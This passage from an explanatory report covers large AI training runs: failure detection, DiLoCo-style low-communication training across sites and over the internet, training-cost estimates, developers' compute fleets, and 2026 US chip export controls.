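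Lei and colleagues catch such errors during training by checking results. Where the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory, the two versions should match bit for bit. For matrix multiplication, the software uses a checksum. If C = A × B, then adding up each row of C must give the same numbers as multiplying A by the row sums of B. Rounding makes the two differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the software adds in 32-bit numbers and repeats any suspicious calculation before raising an alarm. The operators then remove the GPU and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The checks slowed training by 0.86 per cent. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that recalculating only the latest step was also effective if the software caught the error at once.

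Without such checks, engineers have to search the cluster for the faulty machine. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs ByteDance had found, according to Zheng and colleagues, because many faults appear only with particular data. ByteDance therefore replays the real training job. To find one bad machine among 24, for example, the software runs the job on six groups of four, then regroups the machines so that no two from the same group stay together. The faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups.

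Chips wear out, so testing them before a run is not enough. In ByteDance's cluster, 40 per cent of these defects appeared about a year after the GPUs went into service.

### What failures cost

Developers pay for GPUs even while the GPUs are restarting, repeating work or standing in reserve. If Llama 3.1 405B's productive time was just over 90 per cent throughout, up to 3 million of its 30.8 million GPU-hours were wasted, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire run took. Spare machines add proportionally more to the cost of a small cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four spare servers for the 60 that trained the 65-billion-parameter model, while ByteDance needed four for 1,024.

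The rest of the loss from failures depends heavily on the engineers' skill. Only three of Llama 3's 466 interruptions needed significant manual work. The developers of the Salamandra models, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters, had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). ByteDance's automation consists of about 40,000 lines of code.

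Published papers now explain most of these methods, but some problems appear only at full scale. Solar Open's operators hit a storage bottleneck with 60 servers that had not appeared in tests on two to four. Meta built a tool that simulates a 100,000-GPU cluster on ordinary processors, and found that one step in its recovery software would take nine seconds at that size. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

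This know-how is a minor barrier at a few hundred GPUs, where failures are days apart and a simple setup loses only a few per cent of its time. It matters much more on the largest clusters. If each save takes one minute and each restart takes ten, a team renting 100,000 GPUs could lose more than half of its GPU time.

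## Training across separate sites with infrequent synchronisation

A developer that can't get enough GPUs or electricity in one place can try to train a model across several sites, but exchanging gradients between them is slow. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-3's gradient takes up 700 gigabytes, which would take 56 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The estimate of 14 seconds per training step assumes 10,000 GPUs, and it still holds if they are split evenly between two sites, because each site handles half the batch. The GPUs would then compute for 14 seconds and wait for 56. Sending two bytes per parameter would cut the wait to 28 seconds, which is still twice the computing time.

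A faster link would need to carry about 7.6 terabits a second to keep waiting down to 5 per cent of the time. Low-communication training instead uses the existing link less often. If each site trains alone for 500 steps, it computes for 7,000 seconds (nearly two hours) between 56-second exchanges, which take up 0.8 per cent of the time. With eight sites, a ring all-reduce makes each site send 1.75 times as much data, and their share rises to 1.4 per cent.

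Each site's copy of the model differs from the others between synchronisations, so the calculation is no longer the same as in a synchronous run. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting model is as good.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. It uses two optimisers. The inner one trains the copy at each site, and the outer one combines the copies. With M sites and H steps between exchanges, one round goes as follows:

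1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Site number m takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text and ends with its own parameters, θ_m. The GPUs within a site still synchronise at every step.
3. Each site works out how far it has moved: Δ_m = θ − θ_m
4. The sites average these changes in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M
5. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It updates a running total of past changes, v, called the momentum, and then the shared parameters:
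   - new v = μ × old v + Δ
   - new θ = old θ − η × (Δ + μ × new v)
6. Every site replaces its parameters with the new θ and begins the next round.

Douillard and colleagues used a momentum coefficient μ of 0.9 and an outer learning rate η of 0.7. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, so the average change Δ is 0.08, and simple averaging would put the parameter at 0.92. In the first round the momentum term v is also 0.08, so DiLoCo moves the parameter by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), to 0.894. If the next round gives the same average change, v grows to 0.152 and the parameter moves by 0.15, nearly twice the average change, because momentum speeds up movement when successive rounds change a parameter in the same direction.

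Simple averaging is the older method. McMahan and colleagues used it in 2017 for federated averaging, in which phones train a shared model on their users' private data and send back only the updated model. Research on local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser), which dates back to 1993 in some forms, used the same idea to reduce communication. In 2021, Reddi and colleagues replaced the averaging step with an outer optimiser. DiLoCo adapted their scheme to language models, with a form of Adam inside each site, momentum between sites, and hundreds of inner steps. There was reason to doubt this would work, because Ortiz and colleagues had found in 2021 that local SGD lost quality on image recognition with 16 or more copies of the model.

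### Why the copies drift apart

Each site trains on different text, so its gradients contain different noise, and every step starts from parameters that earlier noise has already moved. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) of the company Pluralis Research give a limit on the drift in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*:

average squared distance between two copies ≤ 2 × (inner learning rate)² × gradient variance × H

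By this formula, the distance itself grows with the square root of H, as in a random walk. The proof assumes simpler optimisers than the ones people use, but the measurements fit it well. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest distance between the copies and their average was 65.5 with 100 steps between exchanges, 148.1 with 500 and 204.2 with 1,000. The last two are 2.26 and 3.12 times the first, close to the square roots of 5 and 10 (2.24 and 3.16).

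Drift does harm because averaging several good sets of parameters may not produce a good set, and the risk grows with the distance between them. Averaging also cancels out much of the work, because the changes from different sites are almost at right angles to one another, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports. The average of M such changes, all of the same length, is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. It has about 35 per cent of their length with eight sites and 25 per cent with 16. To correct this, Google averages the lengths and the directions separately and then multiplies them together. For a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 16 simulated sites, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

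Extra sites bring less and less benefit for another reason too. If the batch stays the same, each site gets a smaller and noisier share of it. If each site keeps a full batch, the total soon exceeds the size at which more tokens per step still help. Douillard and colleagues tried the second option. Eight sites reached a perplexity of 15.02 and 64 sites reached 14.96, with eight times the computation. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.)

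### How much quality it costs

The original experiments used small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model synchronously for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight workers, which trained for another 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500. Each worker trained on a different kind of text.

| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
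|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than the synchronous run that used the same computation and time. The comparison may favour DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned its outer optimiser but left the inner optimiser's settings unchanged, and a much larger batch, like the synchronous run's, usually needs a different learning rate. Doing the same computation sequentially gave a better model but took eight times as long (last row).

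Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. They did this for seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps, then used the trends to choose settings for two larger models. The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss was than synchronous training's on the same number of tokens.

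| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not run |

The gap generally shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for training large models this way. With four sites, however, it was slightly wider for the largest model, at 10 billion parameters, than for the next largest, at 4 billion. The outer optimiser also complicates the comparison, because Charles and colleagues found that it lowers the loss even with a single site, where there is nothing to combine. Compared with that single-site version, training across four sites raised the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model by about 0.5 per cent.

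These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly with scale. On the study's fitted curve for synchronous training, a loss 1.1 per cent higher corresponds to a model about 11 per cent smaller. The researchers trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of model size. Using eight sites for the 2.4-billion-parameter model therefore wasted about a fifth of the computation. The same calculation for four sites and 10 billion parameters gives about 6 per cent, much less than a slow link would waste in synchronous training.

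Charles and colleagues also simulated the link speed that larger models would need. For a 405-billion-parameter model to spend half its time computing, synchronous training would need 126.5 gigabits a second, and DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps would need 2.0. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the figures were 323.8 and 4.3. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across distant sites because the sites have to exchange all the parameters, while each token requires computation only for the active ones.

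The studies disagree about how long the sites can train alone. Douillard and colleagues found that raising the number of training steps between synchronisations from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. Charles and colleagues, who tested gaps of up to 300 steps, found that larger models tolerated long gaps better. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that larger models tolerated them worse, and that raising the gap from 100 to 1,000 steps increased the perplexity of their 1.5-billion-parameter model from 18.65 to 28.17.

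The length of the runs probably explains much of the difference. At about 524,000 tokens per step, the 10 billion tokens in that last test make only 19,000 steps, so with H at 1,000 the copies synchronised 19 times. The model in Douillard's test had 64 rounds and began with synchronous training. Charles and colleagues also retuned the outer learning rate for each value of H and found that longer gaps needed a higher rate, while Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept it at 0.7. A gap of 500 steps may be reasonable in a run of several hundred thousand steps, but no one has published a test of it on a model anywhere near GPT-3's size.

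### The nanochat test

Loss may not capture everything that matters about a model. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* Nanochat is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program that takes a model through every stage from raw text to a working chatbot. The researchers trained its standard model, with about 550 million parameters, on eight GPUs that each acted as a separate site and synchronised every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps afterwards. They also trained a hybrid that used DiLoCo only for pretraining.

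| Test after fine-tuning | Synchronous throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the first two tests, so the DiLoCo models had learned almost nothing that helped them there. Returning to synchronous training did not fix this. Acker and colleagues conclude that the internal representations of the model copies at different sites drift apart in a way that doesn't show up in the loss and can't be undone by later training.

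However, DiLoCo's loss during pretraining was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the synchronous run's. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size trained across eight sites. Acker and colleagues took their settings from that study but synchronised less than a third as often, and their gap was three to four times as large. The simplest explanation is that they started fine-tuning from a weaker model. To show damage that the loss doesn't reveal, one would have to compare DiLoCo and synchronous base models with the same loss.

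Google's engineers responded with their own test, using 5-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens. After identical light post-training, the DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a general knowledge test, against 21.4 for the synchronous model. It did better in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same in programming and on a multilingual test. A second DiLoCo model, trained through simulated hardware failures, scored 18.3 in general knowledge and 28.7 in mathematics. The two DiLoCo models differed by almost seven points in mathematics, so single runs are too noisy to show which method is better. But neither model collapsed as the nanochat ones did, and both showed a small loss in general knowledge.

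### Sites that do not wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, the sites have to wait for the slowest one at the end of each round, and the link sits idle for hours and then carries the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes both problems. It builds on an earlier variant, Streaming DiLoCo, that divides the parameters into pieces and sends one piece at a time. Google used 24 pieces and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one piece is sent at each step. For GPT-3, each piece would be about 29 gigabytes and would take 2.3 seconds to send on the 100-gigabit link. The sites can compute during the transfer, so it would add no time to a 14-second step.

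A separate program on ordinary processors collects the pieces, applies the outer optimiser and sends back the result. It gives more weight in the average to sites that have processed more text. It needs only one site to report before it goes ahead, but first waits briefly for the others. In a test with two types of Google chip running at different speeds, the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 when the program stopped waiting for all eight sites, and rose to 55.3 when it allowed a short delay.

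To test the effect of failures, the engineers simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year, about six times Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU. The table gives the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. The middle column is for synchronous software that can continue with fewer chips after a failure.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, fixed size | Synchronous, can shrink | Eight independent sites |
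|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Independent sites lose less time because a failure stops only one of them. According to the paper's rule of thumb, a system with M sites does about as well as a single site with M times fewer chips. Google's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88 per cent with 27 per cent. Comparing 88 per cent with 58 per cent is fairer, since large developers already have software that can shrink a job.

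The engineers then trained real models on thousands of chips and replayed the simulated failures. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the failures simulated for a 1.2-million-chip cluster averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained synchronously without failures. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters and trained on 141 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute.

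Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 gigabits a second between them. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre, and more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same links. In its paper, Google calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

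According to Google's announcement, training across eight data centres requires 0.84 gigabits a second, against 198 for synchronous training. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model that spends 95 per cent of its time computing. The lower figure assumes that the sites compress their changes from 16 bits per number to four. Without compression, the requirement is 3.3 gigabits a second, still a sixtieth of the figure for synchronous training. Compressing to four bits raised the loss of a test model by only 0.09 per cent, but compressing to two bits raised it by 32 per cent.

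Loose coupling also lets a developer use chips that are free only some of the time. In one test, Google quadrupled the number of sites for half of the run's computation. This cut training time to 62 per cent of the original, with no clear loss of quality. The same extra chips cut a synchronous run's training time only to 80 per cent, because the run had to stop and reorganise whenever the number of chips changed.

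### Home internet speeds

A link of 2 gigabits a second is slow between data centres, but it is faster than most home connections. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues studied single GPUs joined by links of 100 to 200 megabits a second. At that speed, DiLoCo spent only 36 to 53 per cent of the time computing, even when the GPUs synchronised only every 100 steps. An all-reduce also fails entirely if one connection drops.

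The method replaces exact averaging with approximate averaging. Each worker applies its own update and starts the next round immediately, while the workers average all their parameters in the background. An optional second exchange, called gossip, averages the latest changes between random pairs of workers. All workers must wait for this exchange, but it brings their copies of the model closer together. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs after 30 billion tokens, with 100 steps between exchanges.

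| Method | Perplexity | Time spent computing at 100 Mbit/s | At 200 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Background averaging only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging and pairwise gossip | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

The researchers simulated the time shares but trained the models on real GPUs. DiLoCo's loss is about 1.6 per cent higher than that of synchronous training, close to the 1.3 per cent gap that Charles and colleagues found for eight sites and a slightly smaller model. Background averaging loses a little more quality but finishes much sooner. Even though the model has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, training it on a trillion tokens at 200 megabits a second would take an estimated 16 weeks with background averaging and 29 with DiLoCo.

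The number of workers is still limited with DiLoCo. With the same total batch spread over eight GPUs, its perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 18.65, compared with 17.53 for synchronous training. On 16 GPUs, the figures were 19.99 and 17.22.

Other methods send very little data after every step instead of sending everything occasionally. *SPICE* (2026) describes one in which each copy of the model sends a small selection of its parameters directly to a few other copies. In tests, its advantage over other methods without a central exchange grew with the number of copies, but the largest ordinary model tested had only 551 million parameters.

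### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have used low-communication methods to train models on machines owned by different people or firms. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens and allowed only approved participants to join. Nous Research also restricted participation for its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, which was still in training in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections, with participation open to anyone. The model scored about as well as models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, though the paper notes that the models also differed in their training text and recipes.

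Pluralis opened a run to the public in May 2026, after starting it on its own machines. *Agora* (2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP measured over the whole run. The usual formula gives 2.4 × 10^22; the measured figure may be higher because it includes attention. The company divides the model into pipeline stages, so no participant has to store all of it.

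The table compares these runs with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The Covenant-72B figure is based on an assumed trillion tokens, the same number as for INTELLECT-1.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | about 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1 trillion (assumed) | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1,200 |
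| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | about 16,000 |

On that assumption, Covenant-72B took slightly more compute than GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020. The Pluralis run averaged 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s over its 40 days, about the same as 26 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take nearly 1,800 years.

A large parameter count doesn't imply a large amount of training compute. The trade site TAO Daily calls the 100-billion-parameter Orion-100B the largest decentralised run yet announced (*Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*). It used 48 A100 GPUs in five American data centres. An A100 peaks at 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so at that rate the 48 GPUs would need about eleven months to do the estimated computation for Covenant-72B.

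According to Epoch AI estimates summarised in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the compute used in training runs over the internet has been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but the largest internet runs are still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would narrow fourfold each year and close in about five years. But internet runs would have to grow 3.2-million-fold in that time, and their growth has been fast so far partly because the first runs were so small.

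Methods that communicate less would still leave a shortage of GPUs. A run of Grok 4's size would keep 100,000 H100s busy for more than five months at 35 per cent utilisation, and somebody has to own those chips and pay for their electricity. Memory requirements also exclude most volunteers. DiLoCo gives every site a complete copy of the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter the training state of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 1.15 terabytes. Each participant would need a server with many GPUs unless the software split the model between participants, as Pluralis does, but that would again require frequent exchanges over slow links.

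### Frontier developers' own clusters

Large developers also train single models across multiple clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike in INTELLECT-1, one company owns or rents all the machines, chooses the chips, and can pay for fast dedicated links between its sites. At 10 terabits a second, sending GPT-3's 700-gigabyte gradient between two sites would take 0.56 seconds, about 4 per cent of the time. A developer with such a link could keep synchronising at every step, so training on several clusters is not evidence that it uses DiLoCo.

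Developers will have more reason to split training across sites if runs reach their maximum useful length and they have to add chips faster instead. Electricity is another reason, since a single site can draw only as much power as the local grid and its own generators can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and puts the first version of xAI's Colossus at 350 megawatts. It forecasts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

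Low-communication methods could still be useful sooner to a company with spare chips in several regions, which could add those chips to a run without building new links. Google presents Decoupled DiLoCo partly as a way to do this. A run split this way would also be harder for outsiders to recognise, since no single site would have to be exceptionally large.

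## Working out who can pay for a run

The quickest way to price a training run is to multiply its GPU-hours by the hourly rental price of a GPU. Li did this for GPT-3 in 2020, using the lowest V100 price Li could find, which was $1.50 an hour with a three-year commitment. At that price, 355 GPU-years cost about $4.6 million. OpenAI's later figure of 3.55 million GPU-hours gives $5.3 million.

A developer that owns its chips pays differently. It buys them once, uses them for many runs, and loses money as they age. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore count only the value that the chips lose during the run, plus the electricity. They assume that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value each year, because newer chips make the same speed cheaper:

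hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The 8,760 converts hours into years. The 0.32 is the yearly loss, slightly above 28 per cent because the formula treats the decline as a straight line.

A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018, or $23,800 with its share of the server and network. By March 2020, about when GPT-3's training would have started, that value had fallen to about $13,800. The run used 405 GPU-years, so the hardware lost about $1.8 million in value. Electricity adds roughly $90,000 if each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, drew 0.36 kilowatts and power cost seven cents a kilowatt-hour. The total is $1.9 million, a little over a third of the rental figure.

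Across all the models they studied, Cottier and colleagues found that renting was about twice as expensive as owning. A rental price covers the provider's buildings, staff, loans, idle machines and profit, which the ownership formula leaves out. Large developers also negotiate prices well below the public ones, so Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for these developers.

Both methods can be checked against two models whose developers disclosed what they had spent. Meta's OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, cost $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, between the ownership estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2.0 million. The ownership estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or four, so these figures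 are good only for rough comparisons.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP at 2026 prices

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 80 million H100-hours at 35 per cent utilisation:

80 million × $2.74 = $219 million

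At the advertised price, the run would cost $282 million. Newer chips are cheaper for the same work. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour in November for a group of recent chips that includes Nvidia's Blackwell B200. If a Blackwell chip with a peak of 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s rents for that much, the run would cost about $173 million.

The ownership method needs a purchase price, so suppose that an H100 cost $50,000, including its share of the server and network. If the chips were new when the run began, they would lose about $147 million in value, and electricity would add about $6 million. If they were already three years old, each would be worth $19,000 under the formula, and the whole run would cost about $62 million.

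The lower figure probably understates the cost in 2026, because old chips have not lost value as the formula assumes. H100 rental prices rose 35 per cent during the year and H200 prices rose 160 per cent, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A company that trains on its own three-year-old H100s gives up the chance to rent them out at $2.74 an hour, so its real cost is closer to the rental price than its accounts show.

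Cottier and colleagues found that the ownership cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval: 2.0 to 2.9). They estimated GPT-4's ownership cost at $40 million, and on that trend the largest runs would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would rent for about $670 million at the October price. Halving that to approximate the ownership cost gives about $340 million, close to the roughly $300 million the trend implies for July 2025. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, so there is no public evidence yet of a billion-dollar one.

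### What the price of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's figure for V3 is the best-known price of this kind. The company multiplied 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 and got $5.576 million. Neither the GPU-hours nor the price includes earlier research and trial runs, and the price also leaves out salaries. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, but that compares one run with a whole year's budget.

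The table gives dollar amounts for the shares of research compute that Denain and Wu found went to final runs. They priced the final runs at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
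| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Z.ai's true share is probably a little lower, because its total covers only computing bought from other companies, not its own machines. If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, the compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The comparison is loose because a year's research also serves later models.

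Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based partly on GPT-3's smaller versions and partly on what the OPT and BLOOM teams reported. The ratios for all three companies in the table are higher, at 4.4 to 10, and so is the ratio for Ai2's Olmo 3, at 5.6. Developers may now use more compute for experiments than they did in 2022, or the earlier teams may have left some experiments out of their reports.

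Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that researchers and engineers, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. They estimate that hardware for GPT-3's whole development cost $4 million, which implies a total of $6 million to $9 million. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $90 million, and the number of people credited rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4.

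A newcomer may also have to pay for the chips up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million that the run used up. The chips kept most of their value after the run, but somebody had to raise the $800 million first. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s 33 days, and at $50,000 each those chips would cost $5 billion. A developer can avoid buying chips by renting them, if a cloud company has a cluster that large free and will rent it out for a month.

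### Who has the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer uses, whoever owns it. The figures are for December 2025, with every chip converted to the number of H100s that have the same computing power. The last column shows how long each developer's whole fleet would take to do 10^26 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation.

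| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.1 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.8 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.3 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5.4 days |

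No developer could use its whole fleet this way. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for answering users' requests. The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the AI laboratories and other work.

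OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The $219 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP equals about two days of Anthropic's spending at that rate, but it is more than MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

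Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the five developers, so the machines for another large run exist. A newcomer would have to outbid those users, though, and the rise in rental prices during 2026 suggests that few of the machines are idle.

Large runs also need many chips in one place, or in a few places with fast links between them. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, reached about 81,000 in August 2026. In a November 2026 summary, Epoch AI put this at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site. It would be about 5 per cent of the 1.5 million H100s given earlier for Colossus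 2.

Horinger is therefore about as large as the biggest site in the world was two years earlier. It could do 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks if Huawei gave the whole site to one run and the Ascend chips also reached 35 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion including buildings, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as Colossus 2, which draws about 946 megawatts in total according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

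### Export controls

Part of the reason for this gap is that the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In a rule issued on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department said it aimed to make it harder for companies based there to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) The controls began in October 2022, and an update a year later covered the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. They loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for H200-class chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions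 that included a limit of half the number shipped to American customers. By May, officials had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, though approvals are not completed sales (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The new rule tightens the controls by targeting chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

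The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s to companies based in the restricted countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). At 35 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could train GPT-3 in two weeks and DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 12 years. The limit therefore allows a good deal of useful training and restricts only the largest runs, though a company could avoid it by spreading a run across several data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nvidia reportedly paused server orders for the first four ten days later. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get licences. The interim rule is open for public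 comment until 18 January 2027.

Supporters of the controls argue that China can't make up the difference itself. Chips like Huawei's need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The 879,868 chips approved by May would equal nearly eleven sites the size of Horinger, so the licensing decision matters more to Chinese developers in the short term than Huawei's construction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagrees about these older chips. He said in November that China's remote access was now closed off and that no further limits were needed.

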